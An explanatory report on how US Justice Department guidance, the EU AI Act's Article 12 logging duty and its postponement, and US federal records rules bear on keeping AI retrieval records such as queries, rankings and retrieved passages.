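Official rules on AI records have so far focused on what a system did. On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". An executive order in September had told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". In the announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, urged companies to define what agents may do, monitor their effects and "welcome independent testing".

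*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo under which prosecutors ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings and of what the AI system did. The sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. Prosecutors are also told to examine whether a company acted reasonably if it chose zero data retention, where the model's provider doesn't store prompts or outputs.

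None of this creates a duty to keep retrieval records. According to the memo's cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. The guidance matters only once prosecutors are assessing a company, and the published accounts of it do not mention retrieval.

The memo could still cover retrieval records indirectly. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract overnight. If the agent took the price from an outdated list that its retriever had ranked first, an account of what it did would be incomplete without the retrieved passages. Under zero data retention, the model's provider would have no copy of those passages, but a company that runs its own search step could keep them, because retrieval happens before the prompt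 goes to the provider. The memo's test would be much harder to extend to the current price list that the retriever missed. An account of the agent's actions could be accurate without that list, although a prosecutor asking why the controls failed might want to know that the retriever missed it.

Companies have a modest incentive to go further. The memo, as quoted by Smalley, allows prosecutors to credit a programme that gives AI risks proper attention and resources "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". A saved audit plan and its results would be useful evidence of that attention.

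The EU's AI Act includes a logging duty that has not started to apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. High-risk systems include AI that helps judges research facts and law, but probably not an ordinary research assistant or shop chatbot.

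The article's general rule does not mention queries, ranks or retrieved passages. The article specifies in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record, among other things, when each use began and ended, the database searched and the input data that led to a match. They need not include the input data from searches that found nobody. A regulator could reasonably argue that a legal research tool's retrieved passages are events relevant to its risks. The argument for recording what ranked below the cutoff is weaker, because the text never mentions what a search excluded.

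The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay also applies to the rules on keeping the logs, including the requirement that organisations using a high-risk system keep them for at least six months, as Robinson explains. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not settle whether a new embedding model or chunk size would be a significant change.

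Another part of the same regulation could apply to retrieval records sooner. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office may order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance with the Act. Such an order could cover index versions and full rankings, but it would apply only from the date it was issued, so it could not recover rankings the company had never saved.

Standards and guidance may eventually fill in the details. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final ballot in August 2026, according to Robinson. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Those logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper calls for better records of how people delegate to the system, oversee it and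 correct it. Tool-call logs might capture an agent's queries, but not necessarily the ranking each query produced.

US government agencies have more freedom to discard such material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts, outputs and audit trails can become records, for example if an agency relies on them in a decision. Even then, some count as intermediary records, which the agency may destroy once it has created the document that follows from them. An agency that treated a list of retrieved passages this way could lawfully delete it once an official had finished the memo based on the AI's answer.
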